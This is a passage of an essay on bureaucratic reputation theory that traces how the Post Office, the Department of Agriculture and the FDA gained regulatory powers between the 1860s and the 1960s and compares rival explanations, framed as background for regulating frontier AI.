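# How regulators' reputations drive the growth of their powers, and what this implies for AI safety regulation

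## What reputation, autonomy and regulatory expansion mean

Bureaucratic reputation theory describes how government agencies gain, keep and lose power. Its main claim is that an agency's power depends on what outsiders believe about it as well as on its statutes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter built the theory from two histories, one of United States federal departments from the 1860s to the 1920s and one of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a prescription drug in the country. Other scholars have since applied the theory to agencies in Europe and Latin America, as Rimkutė recounts in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (2022). The theory matters for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a legislature that gives a regulator narrow powers needs some idea of whether those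 powers will stay narrow.

Explaining why an agency grows means explaining why its officials would want more power and why anyone would give it to them. New duties bring officials more work, more critics and new ways to fail. Interviewed for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter called it a myth that the FDA is "power hungry". He said its officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health, and that they argue among themselves about what a credible course of action would be. Legislators lose some control over any decision they hand to an agency, yet they still hand decisions over, sometimes against powerful opposition. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) opens with Congress's 1905 transfer of the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to the Agriculture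 Department's forestry bureau. The bureau's chief, Gifford Pinchot, had campaigned for the transfer. Only two years earlier, Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud".

### Reputation and its four parts

Organizational reputation is what outside audiences believe about an agency's competence, integrity, expertise and fairness. An audience is any group whose opinion the agency depends on, such as legislators, a profession, the press, courts, industry or patients. Audiences want different things, so one agency can have several reputations at once. In a draft of *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) described both the FDA's warm public image as a protector of patients and the fiercer image its officials project to drug companies.

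A good reputation helps an agency most when no other organization shares it. Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, says one element of the theory is that reputation lets an agency claim a unique contribution to the public good. Carpenter argues that an agency's autonomy will not be stable if politicians can easily find a good substitute for its plans.

Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four parts, which *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes from his FDA book as questions. Performance is whether the agency gets things right. Rimkutė adds that audiences also judge performance by vigour, such as whether a regulator is strong enough to coerce the firms it oversees. Technical skill is whether the agency has the knowledge and methods to get things right. Procedure is whether it follows the steps that law and science prescribe.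 Morality is whether it shows compassion for the people its decisions affect, and whether any interest has captured or improperly influenced it.

These parts can conflict. In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, James Q. Wilson imagines a welfare department that delivers every benefit check within 24 hours of the application. One senator is pleased, but another is irritated because such speed almost surely means looser eligibility standards and money for people who do not qualify. In Carpenter's terms, the department has gained on performance and lost on procedure, and Wilson argues that no objective standard settles the trade-off. Officials who cannot satisfy everyone have to decide whose good opinion they need most.

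### Why autonomy differs from formal independence

Carpenter's definition of bureaucratic autonomy requires that officials act on their own wishes and that politicians and organized interests defer to them despite preferring some other action, or none. An agency that does what Congress already wanted has not shown autonomy in this sense, even if it looks free. Caughey et al. similarly write that autonomy requires independence of both will and action.

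An agency is formally independent when a statute sets it apart from the ordinary departments and shields it, at least in principle, from party control. Congress gave that status to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railroad regulator it created in 1887, and to the Federal Trade Commission, which it created in 1914. On Carpenter's reading, neither had much autonomy, because both took orders from the dominant coalitions in Congress. The Transportation Act of 1920 required the ICC to draw up a national plan for merging railroads. The commission started work that May, asked Congress every year from 1926 to 1928 to take the job away, and adopted a plan in 1929.

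Legal authority and money do not guarantee autonomy either. The Interior Department controlled vast public lands and distributed billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the most politically feeble agency in American government before the New Deal. Pinchot's bureau was part of an ordinary cabinet department but still got the policies it wanted.

Other scholars use the word differently. *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a review of American administrative law and political science, treats autonomy as the degree of discretion an agency should get from its political principals, the elected officials entitled to direct it. An observer could estimate this from statutes and procedural rules. Carpenter's kind of autonomy is harder to observe, because one has to know what the politicians wanted and that they gave way. The evidence for the forest reserves is unusually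 good because Cannon had attacked the transfer on the House floor. When legislators stay silent, they may be deferring or they may agree, and an observer can't tell which from the outcome alone.

### Three kinds of regulatory expansion

An agency's remit is the set of products, firms or activities it may regulate. Regulatory expansion means a wider remit, or stronger powers within the existing one. It can happen in three ways, which differ mainly in who has to consent.

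The plainest form of regulatory expansion is a new statute, such as the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which authorized the federal regulation of food and medicines that the FDA now carries out. Congress passes the statute, but the idea for it may come from elsewhere. Harvey Wiley, chief of the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, had campaigned for such a law for twenty years, and Carpenter credits Wiley and his associates with writing it. Showing that an agency sought a power therefore takes separate evidence from showing that Congress granted it.

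An agency can also claim power under a law already in force. After the 1905 transfer, Pinchot imposed fees on logging, mining and ranching that Carpenter writes were never contemplated in the act. One of Cannon's allies complained of an "audacious Departmental assumption of power". The fees increased Pinchot's control over land that Congress had just put in his charge. An agency goes further when it makes a jurisdictional claim, announcing that existing law lets it regulate something it has never regulated before. Maor has modelled such claims in separate work. Neither kind of claim requires a legislative vote, although a court or a later Congress can undo it.

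The last way an agency can expand is to use its existing power more intensively, demanding more under the same statute and remit. The FDA is well placed to do this because it administers approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow its release. Carpenter distinguishes three powers that the FDA holds. Directive power is the ability to order companies to do things, such as meeting manufacturing requirements. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of medicine, as FDA officials did with the three-phase system of clinical trials.

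Much of this leaves little trace. Suppose a company drops a promising compound in the middle phase of its trials because it expects the FDA to reject the drug. The FDA has influenced the company without issuing a decision, and Carpenter notes that such cases rarely reach the news. This kind of growth is therefore the easiest to miss. An agency can also pull back through enforcement discretion, by choosing not to apply rules it says it has the authority to apply.

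### From performance to new authority

Carpenter's explanation of why agencies gain power can be laid out as a chain.

1. An agency does something useful that no other body does as well. Carpenter insists on real capacity here: agencies with strong reputations had more talent, cohesion and efficiency than agencies with weak ones.
2. Several different audiences come to believe in it. The variety matters, because an agency that only one party or industry admires depends on that group. Wiley's bill had more than a hundred organizations behind it, among them the American Medical Association and the Women's Christian Temperance Union.
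3. Politicians defer. They have no equally convincing plan of their own, and the agency's supporters come from too many camps to ignore.
4. The agency gains new authority, whether by statute, by a claim under old law or by pressing harder with what it has.
5. Its officials act to protect the belief that got them there.

The last step turns the chain into a loop. Carpenter writes in his draft, "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power." The loop does not always lead to growth. The finished book, *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter 2010), presents reputation as both the primary source of the FDA's power and one of the ultimate constraints on it. The political scientist Richard Bensel, in a comment printed by the publisher, describes reputation as an asset that gave the agency autonomy and then took it away through ever-increasing expectations of performance.

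The link between an agency's capacity and outsiders' belief in it looks weak. If legislators defer to an agency because it really is better at the job, its reputation may add nothing to the explanation of why its powers grow. Carpenter distinguishes his account from theories that rely on capacity alone, but capacity and reputation rise together in most successful agencies, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The most informative cases are agencies where the two differ, such as a skilled agency that outsiders do not rate highly or a famous one whose skills have decayed. Rimkutė quotes Bertelli and Busuioc, who argue that a strong reputation can disguise regulatory failures for some time. If so, belief in an agency's competence has an effect separate from the competence itself.

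The final step has a different problem, which is that it can fit so many different responses after the event that it explains very little. To protect its reputation, an agency might ask for new powers after a failure, or refuse a duty it expects to do badly. It might approve products faster, or more slowly. Sometimes it only communicates more. When critics attacked the European assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate, the European Chemicals Agency published questions and answers and, as one of its staff told Rimkutė, put far more information on its website than it normally would.

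Carpenter's remedy, which Maor quotes, is to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". A reputational threat is any event or criticism that could lower an audience's opinion of the agency. The advice produces a prediction only if the analyst names the audience and the threat before checking what the agency did. Rimkutė reports that agencies respond most rigorously to threats that hit their known vulnerabilities, which helps somewhat in identifying the threat. But she concedes that researchers still know little about exactly how threats shape an agency's choices.

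### Four rival accounts

The economist William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials maximize their bureau's total budget. He argued that salary, power, patronage and public reputation all rise with the budget, so the budget can serve as a proxy for them. In his model, the bureau offers the legislature a whole program for a total budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject. The bureau can therefore expand output past the point where the last unit is worth what it costs. In his worked example, the marginal value of output Q to the public is 200 − Q, and the cost per unit is 75 + 0.25Q. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, where the two are equal. The bureau produces about 167, where its total budget of roughly 19,444 just covers its total cost and consumers get no surplus. Applied to a regulator, the model predicts that it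 would seek any duty that brings money and show little interest in the rest.

Niskanen also expected bureaucrats to spend a good deal of time on promotion. Pinchot's Forest Service mailed more than nine million circulars a year, but this fits Niskanen's account about as well as Carpenter's, so publicity alone can't show which is right.

Wilson counted the idea that agencies are "always grasping for new functions" among the popular stereotypes that are questionable or incomplete. His counterexample was the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles, which could have offered to collect taxes and parking fines at the same counters but seemed content to provide one service. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), Wilson saw agency heads as guarding their turf and trying to preserve their autonomy, so they avoid tasks that threaten it. In one of Wilson's examples, as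 retold in a reader's review on Goodreads, J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement and organized crime for fear that such work would corrupt his men or blur the bureau's focus. Carpenter could explain Hoover's refusal too, since corrupt agents would have ruined the FBI's reputation. But Carpenter can explain more easily than Wilson why an agency would seek unfamiliar work because its audiences would admire it.

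A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Bendor and Moe (1985) summarize the economic version, in which the regulator is a vote-seeking politician and interest groups reward or punish him according to the wealth he transfers and their own ability to organize. On this view, a regulator's powers should grow where they benefit established firms, for instance by keeping newcomers out. Carpenter objects that the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the FDA's growing powers. Wilson was also sceptical because, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), he thought that agencies now face competing critics instead of loyal allies, partly because the courts had let more groups intervene. These objections weaken the case for capture as a general law of regulation, but an agency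 may still become captured. Carpenter himself says that the FDA intimidated drug companies until the early 1990s but that things have changed since.

Legislative control is the simplest alternative explanation. In Miller and Moe's bargaining model, government growth depends mainly on how the legislature chooses to oversee agencies and organize itself, rather than on budget-maximizing officials. Wilson's own text gives this some support, since he notes that legislatures, courts and interest groups have much of the control over an agency's revenue, staff and goals. If legislators are in charge, an agency's powers should change when they change their minds, and a bold claim of authority should fail soon after a committee with leverage over the agency objects.

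### Observations that would separate the accounts

A visible failure is harm that the public learns of and connects with a regulator's act or omission. If an agency gains power after one, each of these accounts can explain why. Officials may have been repairing their reputation, seeking money, protecting their jurisdiction, helping large firms, or obeying a frightened legislature. The order of events distinguishes these explanations better than the result does. It helps to know who proposed the new power, who opposed it, whether money came with it, and what the agency had turned down before.

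| Account | Powers should grow when | The agency should hold back when | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation (Carpenter) | Several audiences already credit the agency with a rare skill, or a threat makes its present powers look inadequate | The duty risks failure in front of the audience it most needs | Legislators give large powers to an agency that few audiences respected |
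| Budget (Niskanen) | Money comes with the duty | The duty is unfunded | The agency refuses a funded duty, or fights for an unfunded one |
| Autonomy (Wilson) | The duty fits existing work and keeps rivals away | The duty brings strong critics or divides the agency's focus | The agency campaigns for unfamiliar work that makes enemies |
| Capture | Established firms gain from the rules | Those firms object | The agency wins powers that those firms fought, and uses them against those firms |
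| Legislative control | Legislators want the expansion | A majority or a key committee objects | Legislators let stand an action that they had openly opposed and could have stopped |

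## The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture, 1862–1928

Carpenter's main evidence that agencies can earn power comes from the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture. Officials in both departments won large new duties without first failing in public. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) summarizes his finding that mid-level bureau chiefs thought up the new programs themselves and often got them despite an indifferent or hostile Congress.

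The Post Office was an unlikely place for this to happen. Carpenter's earlier article, *State Building through Reputation Building* (2000), notes that at several points the department employed more Americans than any other organization, public or private. Most of those jobs were patronage positions, which the party in power gave to its supporters. According to the Richmond Fed, the department held more patronage positions than all other departments combined and ran million-dollar deficits every year in the 1880s.

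### Railway mail and moral policing

Postal officials often tried a new service on a small scale before asking Congress to approve it. In 1862 a postal agent fitted a railway car with sorting cases so clerks could sort letters between stations. Two years later the postmaster general ordered a proper test from Chicago. *Postal Enterprise* (Kielbowicz, 2000) cites an account in which the service began despite indifference from Congress and ridicule from businessmen. Within months, Congress passed a law approving the employment of railway mail clerks.

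Officials could start a program without Congress, but they needed congressional money to keep it running. In 1875 they persuaded some railroads to run fast trains timed for the mail, and the first one from New York to Chicago carried 33 tons. The next year Congress cut what it paid the railroads by 10 percent, and within ten days the railroads stopped cooperating. The trains came back only after Congress set up a special fund in 1877.

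The department also became better at its ordinary work. *Strengthening State Capacity* used postal records from more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905 to compare post offices as civil service reform gradually spread. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs and handled more mail per worker. This fits Carpenter's claim that strong reputations rested on real capacity. But the reform came from a law Congress passed in 1883, so the department did not build all of that capacity itself.

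Postal officials earned a separate reputation as moral guardians. Carpenter calls them the prime movers behind the Comstock law of 1873, which banned pornography from the mail, and the Anti-Lottery Law of 1890. Anthony Comstock, the anti-vice campaigner who enforced the 1873 law for the department, had support from prohibitionists, wealthy members of vice-suppression societies and doctors who opposed abortion. After 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use this policing power against their political opponents. Postal officials refused, which is good evidence of autonomy because they were defying their own party's leaders.

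### Rural free delivery

In 1890 only about a quarter of Americans had their mail delivered free. Farm families typically went to town for it once a week. John Wanamaker, a department store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, used a small appropriation from Congress to try free delivery in 46 communities. He declared the experiment a success, although it had tested small towns and villages instead of country roads. He then encouraged farmers to petition Congress and asked for $6 million, but Congress refused.

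Local postmasters had reason to oppose the idea, because many kept general stores where farmers who came in for their letters also bought goods. Wanamaker's successor as postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, declined to spend $10,000 that Congress had voted for a true rural test, and later declined another $20,000. He said a national service would cost at least $20 million, a figure that *Rural delivery*, from the letter carriers' union NALC, describes as guesswork. The next postmaster general, William Wilson, also had doubts, but he complied when Congress voted $40,000. The first routes opened in October 1896 in West Virginia, his home state.

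Officials built support for the program once it was running. In 1898 August Machen, who supervised free delivery, helped introduce a rule requiring farmers to petition for a route. The petitions showed congressmen how many voters wanted the service, and each new route created a group of people who would resist losing it. City newspapers and catalogue companies also gained, since they could reach farms directly. Congress made rural delivery permanent in 1902.

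### Savings banks and parcels

Postal savings took much longer. Postmaster General John Creswell proposed savings banks in post offices after the financial panic of 1873, but his successor dropped the plan the following year. Members of Congress introduced eighty bills for such banks between 1873 and 1910, and bankers lobbied against them. Supporters argued that many Americans had no savings bank within reach. In 1909 the country had one bank for every 270 square miles and one post office for every 50.

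Kielbowicz credits the banking panic of 1907 with the final push for the 1910 law. This is the closest any Post Office case comes to a decisive disaster, though private banks had failed and the Post Office had not. According to Carpenter, officials took advantage of the panic by presenting the plan as a way to encourage saving among the poor, appealing to European immigrants who distrusted private banks, and working with welfare reformers, journalists and farm groups.

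Carpenter also writes that this coalition beat back the bankers' attempts to limit the department's discretion. That victory looks smaller in light of the statute, which created postal savings over the bankers' objections but gave them many of the terms they wanted. Congress set the interest rate at 2 percent, when private banks were paying about 3.5 percent on average. It also capped the size of accounts and told the department to redeposit the money in solvent local banks where it could.

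Parcel post put the Post Office into direct competition with the private express companies. Before 1913 the Post Office accepted no package over four pounds and charged the equivalent of $320 a ton, compared with about $28 by railway express. The express companies had strong reasons to fight parcel post, but by 1911 years of exposés had damaged them so badly that they mostly stayed in the background. Small-town shopkeepers and their suppliers led the opposition, because they expected cheap parcels to send their customers to the big catalogue companies. The main farm organizations, the Grange and the National Farmers' Union, campaigned for parcel post, and by 1912 the Republican, Democratic and Progressive parties had all endorsed it.

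Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock did not get the government monopoly he wanted. He argued that without one, private firms would take the profitable routes and leave the rest to the Post Office. Senator Jonathan Bourne, who did the most to design the plan, chose competition. The law set an 11-pound limit and made postage rise with distance, which kept the government service's terms closer to those of its rivals.

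The same law let the postmaster general change weights, rates and zones with the consent of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress had always set the basic terms for every other class of mail. Within a year a new postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had cut rates and sharply raised the weight limit, and the express companies had stopped competing in many small towns. Congress reacted in 1916 by requiring the commission to examine such changes more thoroughly, then restored the original wording in 1925.

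Wanamaker also wanted the Post Office to run the country's telegraph and telephone systems, and the reformers who backed postal savings and parcel post usually agreed. AT&T opposed this, and Congress never made postal control permanent. The department had much the same reputation and many of the same allies in all three campaigns, so neither can fully explain why only postal savings and parcel post succeeded. The strength of the opposition must have mattered as well, and the express companies were much easier to beat after the press had discredited them.

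### Wiley's food law and Pinchot's forests

The Department of Agriculture had an easier start because experts already ran much of it. American Affairs cites the department's bureau chiefs as an example of the "islands of expertise" that flourished amid patronage. Two of them, Harvey Wiley and Gifford Pinchot, are Carpenter's strongest cases.

Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, studied what manufacturers put into food. Republican Congresses voted down his food and drug bill in the late 1890s and early 1900s, with Speaker Joseph Cannon among the opponents. Wiley and his colleagues kept sending Congress data from their studies and lectured around the country, and by 1905 "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. His supporters included farmers in the Grange, state officials, chemists, women's clubs and the National Board of Trade, a business group. Opponents dropped away one by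 one, and the bill became the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The scandal over Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about filth in Chicago's meatpacking plants, may have helped at the end, but the campaign was already nearly twenty years old when the book came out, a few months before the act passed.

After the vote, the coalition's members defended the bureau whenever opponents tried to narrow what the department could do. Opponents who lose the fight over a statute can still try to weaken it later, so an agency has a practical reason to want many different allies.

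Pinchot took a similar approach to the forest reserves. He used his scientific and professional friends and heavy publicity to convince much of the press that his bureau understood forestry better than anyone else in the country. The women's clubs and the National Board of Trade supported both him and Wiley. The Audubon Society, the Sierra Club and organizations of western ranchers also supported Pinchot, even though he intended to restrict grazing and charge for it. He also won over members of the House Public Lands Committee who had applauded Cannon's attack on his bureau two years earlier.

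### What the Interior Department lacked

The Interior Department had been the main regulator of public land in the nineteenth century, but it lost control of the forests to Pinchot. Its reclamation program also failed. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave the department more than $100 million to spend at its own discretion on developing dry land in the West, and its Reclamation Service squandered the money within about ten years. Congress then subjected every project to outside review and took tight control of the program's spending.

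Interior had authority, money and beneficiaries, but on Carpenter's account it lacked a reputation for doing something well that no one else could do. The Reclamation Service received its money before it had shown it could build projects efficiently, and its record then gave legislators a reason to take back its discretion. The department also lacked a varied set of allies. In its pension work it depended on congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, the Union veterans' organization, and had to do what they wanted. Officials' proposal to centralize the pension system met with silence.

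The Reclamation Act counts against the claim that an agency needs a good reputation to gain power, because legislators gave a great deal of discretion to a department that Carpenter himself considers perhaps the feeblest in the government. The case fits better with a narrower claim, that an agency needs a good reputation to keep discretion once it has it.

### Whether Congress wanted these programs anyway

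Critics who think Congress wanted these programs anyway have argued this most forcefully about rural delivery. Kernell and McDonald (1999), in *Congress and America's Political Development*, argue that Republicans in Congress had strong partisan and electoral reasons to replace patronage post offices with rural routes. They estimate that from 1895 to 1898, a first-term Republican who had narrowly taken his seat from a Democrat and was running again got about 17 routes for his district, compared with one or two for a Democrat who had taken a seat from a Republican.

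Samuel Kernell concludes that this was delegation. From 1897 Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency, so legislators could leave the details to officials who wanted the same things. The petition rule suited legislators because they could take credit for new routes and let the department take the blame for refusals. Earlier, Congress had repeatedly offered money for rural delivery while Bissell turned it down. Kernell accepts that the Post Office was becoming more professional, and that Congress might otherwise have thought it risky to delegate so much. But he thinks the department's skill made it a safe agent for Congress without making it independent.

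Carpenter answers in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that Wanamaker started the wave of petitions in 1891, and that the petitions multiplied only when officials made them a condition of getting a route. He also explains Bissell's refusals differently. Wanamaker had asked for $6 million and received a tiny fraction of it, so Bissell thought the program was a political waste of time.

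The point about the petitions is good, since officials did help create the demand that Congress then met. The point about Bissell is weaker, because if the head of the department gave up when Congress paid too little, the department depended on Congress for its direction as well as its money. Carpenter also comes close to Kernell's own explanation when he concedes, in a note, that spending on routes levelled off between 1908 and 1912 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted, and rose afterwards because Democrats felt they were owed some.

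*Delivering the Vote* (2016) found that communities with more routes spread their votes across more parties, and that their representatives moved towards the views of rural voters. Any Republicans who expected the routes to protect their seats may have been disappointed, but the findings don't show what Republicans expected in the 1890s.

Carpenter has two better ways of separating autonomy from delegation. He looks for programs that Congress had rejected and that officials then revived by building a coalition, and he compares departments that faced the same Congresses. If legislators simply got what they wanted, it is hard to explain why Agriculture prospered while Interior lost its forests, unless legislators' preferences happened to differ that way from one policy to the next. Carpenter adds that formal models of delegation usually assume that Congress creates an agency when it delegates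 power. In one count he cites, 79 percent of delegations between 1947 and 1992 went to existing agencies, whose officials can lobby over the terms and point to their record.

Parcel post is a weak case for autonomy if the test is whether an agency overcame prior opposition. Critics blamed the lack of hearings partly on the express companies' influence over Speaker Cannon. The House held its first hearings in April 1910, a month after members revolted against him, and that year's elections brought in a Congress much friendlier to parcel post. The food law and the forest transfer are stronger cases because both passed while Cannon was still Speaker.

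Even the forest transfer leaves some doubt. If the committee members who had applauded Cannon in 1903 sincerely changed their minds, they wanted the transfer by the time they voted for it, and Pinchot's achievement was persuading them. The fees he charged afterwards are clearer evidence, because they stayed in place despite complaints from Cannon's allies.

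## The FDA's power over new drugs, 1937–1966

Wiley's 1906 law gave his bureau little control over medicines. Officials could act against a drug if its label misstated the ingredients or made demonstrably false claims, but a company could sell an untested drug without permission. The bureau took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930. By the mid-1960s, its officials decided what evidence a company needed before it could sell a new drug, and increasingly how researchers should gather that evidence.

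Congress passed the two main laws behind this change in 1938 and 1962, each within months of a drug disaster becoming national news. As Melnick (2011) explains in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, a review of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that FDA officials used the publicity to push through and justify policies they had favoured for years. They could do so because they had persuaded several audiences that the agency was competent and vigilant. Carpenter disputes the more obvious explanation that the disasters caused the laws.

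### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

FDA officials started seeking a stronger law after Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. According to the FDA's history *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, they wanted quality standards for food, a ban on false therapeutic claims, a clear right to inspect factories, and control over cosmetics, medical devices and advertising. The League of Women Voters joined the campaign. Drug makers and defenders of self-medication lobbied against it and won during Roosevelt's first term, according to political scientist Keith Whittington in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) reports that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but the bill had stalled in Congress.

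In the summer of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide as a liquid. Doctors had safely used tablets and powder of the drug to treat streptococcal infections. Massengill's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to test. It distributed 240 gallons of the raspberry-flavoured "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children.

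The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organization, found the cause before the FDA did. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the AMA. Its laboratory identified the poison, and it issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard three days later, from a doctor in New York. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill people. The FDA made the company send a stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. Inspectors checked 20,000 sales slips at one business alone. In South Carolina, one of them found a bottle on a man's grave, where his family had placed his medicines. With help from state and local officials and many doctors, they recovered all but about six gallons. The Scientist reports that the operation saved as many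 as 4,000 lives.

The FDA's legal basis for seizing the drug was flimsy. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so officials could charge the company with misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", they would have had no case. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, told the public that the charge was "technical and trivial" and that only a new law could prevent more deaths. He also named other medicines that had killed or blinded people, including dinitrophenol, a new drug that was still doing both.

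The search was good publicity. Reporters accompanied inspectors as they flew around the country, and the press called it a "nationwide race with death". An FDA chronology records that on 16 November the Senate ordered the Agriculture Department, which then housed the FDA, to report fully on the deaths. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a throat infection.

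According to Carpenter, as Melnick retells his account, most of the victims were African-American men who had taken the drug for venereal disease, and officials deliberately used the photographs to shift attention from them to the girl. Whittington, in the Reason Foundation review, calls early press descriptions of the victims inaccurate, since Massengill had sold the elixir nationally and for many ailments. About a third of the dead were children, so the girl was a less unusual victim than Carpenter's contrast suggests. But out of many deaths, officials still publicized the one most likely to move Congress.

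Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. It required companies to test a new drug and satisfy the FDA that it was safe before selling it. The Act also required labels to list all active ingredients and gave the agency authority over medical devices and most cosmetics, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

The rule requiring testing before sale became the basis of the FDA's later power, but it is unclear how much officials had wanted it before the deaths. A former FDA employee, reviewing Carpenter's book in Asterisk, writes that the agency was already pushing for authority to approve drugs. But the agency's own history does not list that authority among the changes it sought in 1933, and Ballentine writes that Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy. If she is right, the disaster changed the law's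 content as well as its timing. That would weaken Carpenter's claim for 1938, though FDA officials would still deserve credit for having a bill ready and telling Congress how to fix it.

### How a safety law came to cover effectiveness

The 1938 Act required new drugs to be safe, but left officials to work out how companies should prove it. The officials did this with a favoured group of university professors and company researchers, and gradually replaced doctors' testimonials with large, controlled studies.

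Since 1905, the AMA's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had awarded a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective, and federal regulators had often relied on its judgment. The AMA was still ahead of the FDA in 1937. But as the FDA's own reviews became the leading source of information on drug safety, the AMA lost that role and eventually gave up the seal. By the late 1950s, politicians could no longer easily treat the AMA as a substitute for the FDA.

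Officials also began to judge whether drugs worked, although the Act mentioned only safety. They reasoned that nobody could assess a drug's safety apart from its intended use. A risk acceptable in a cancer treatment would be unacceptable in a headache pill, and no risk is worth taking for a drug that does nothing. Opponents replied that deciding whether a drug would help a patient was the doctor's job, and that Congress had given the FDA no authority over it.

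The FDA made other demands under the same law in the 1950s. It required companies to get its reviewers' approval for package inserts and marketing brochures before sending them to doctors, and to submit a new application, with clinical trials, for lower doses of drugs it had already approved. Some field investigators even claimed the right to review personnel policies at drug factories.

These demands support Carpenter's account better than either disaster does. They came years after the 1937 deaths and before the American public had heard of thalidomide, so public panic can't explain them. Congress did not ask for them, and companies objected to several. The agency used its new statute more intensively than its opponents thought Congress had intended.

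### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative developed by the German company Grünenthal, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had recently joined the agency. Under the 1938 Act, a reviewer could hold back a drug if the company's application was inadequate, and Kelsey found that this one left too many questions unanswered. She was still holding the drug back in November 1961, when Merrell told her that Grünenthal was withdrawing it in Germany because of reports of birth defects.

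Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, compared with an estimated 17 in the United States. Truthout puts the American figure at fewer than 50. The 1938 Act had done much of what its supporters wanted, because a company could no longer sell a new drug nationally before the FDA had looked at the evidence.

The drug had still reached many Americans. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go* describes how Merrell had sent millions of pills to more than 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. Its application named only 37 of those doctors, and when the German news arrived, the company wrote only to them. Kelsey believed that Merrell had warned everyone who had the drug. Hundreds of the American women who took it were pregnant. Thalidomide was a near miss for the country as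 a whole, but it was also a failure of oversight, which newspapers mostly overlooked while celebrating Kelsey. American survivors were still lobbying Congress for support in September 2024, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

Most Americans learned about thalidomide surprisingly late. TIME magazine covered the birth defects in February 1962, including the drug's American brand name. Merrell withdrew its application in March. In April, the heart specialist Helen Taussig, who had investigated the cases in Europe, told Kelsey that perhaps 6,000 babies had been affected in Germany alone. The New York Times reported her findings on page 37, but there was still little public alarm.

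Taussig's warnings got the attention of Senator Estes Kefauver's staff. Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing. The FDA had helped draft a reform bill, but it had stalled in Congress. His antitrust subcommittee's staff gave the story to the Washington Post, whose reporter Morton Mintz then interviewed Kelsey at the FDA. His article ran on the front page on 15 July under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

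The leak worked. President Kennedy cited thalidomide on 1 August when he called for more protection against "harmful or worthless" drugs, and a week later he gave Kelsey the government's highest award for a career civil servant. He signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* records. The amendments required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA more authority over clinical research and required companies to disclose side effects and generic names, as Collins notes in *Frances Oldham Kelsey*.

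The rule on effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide. Nobody disputed that the drug worked as a sedative, and the FDA had used its existing safety power to keep it off the market. The new rule matched what officials had been doing for years, which is why Melnick is convinced by Carpenter's claim that the 1962 law "merely legitimated" an expansion that had already happened. Taussig had a better argument for changing the safety rules. She warned that thalidomide could have passed under existing American law, and wanted companies to test drugs on pregnant animals.

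### Phased trials and influence over research

The provisions on clinical research did address an actual failure. Merrell had been able to distribute an unapproved drug on a huge scale while the FDA knew about only a few dozen of the doctors involved. In 1963 the agency issued rules requiring a company to submit its plans and identify its investigators before testing a new drug on people. The rules divided testing into three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to a small number of people to study its toxicity and how the body handles it. In the second, they try it on a limited number of patients with the disease. In the third, they run much larger trials to establish whether the drug is safe and effective enough for general use.

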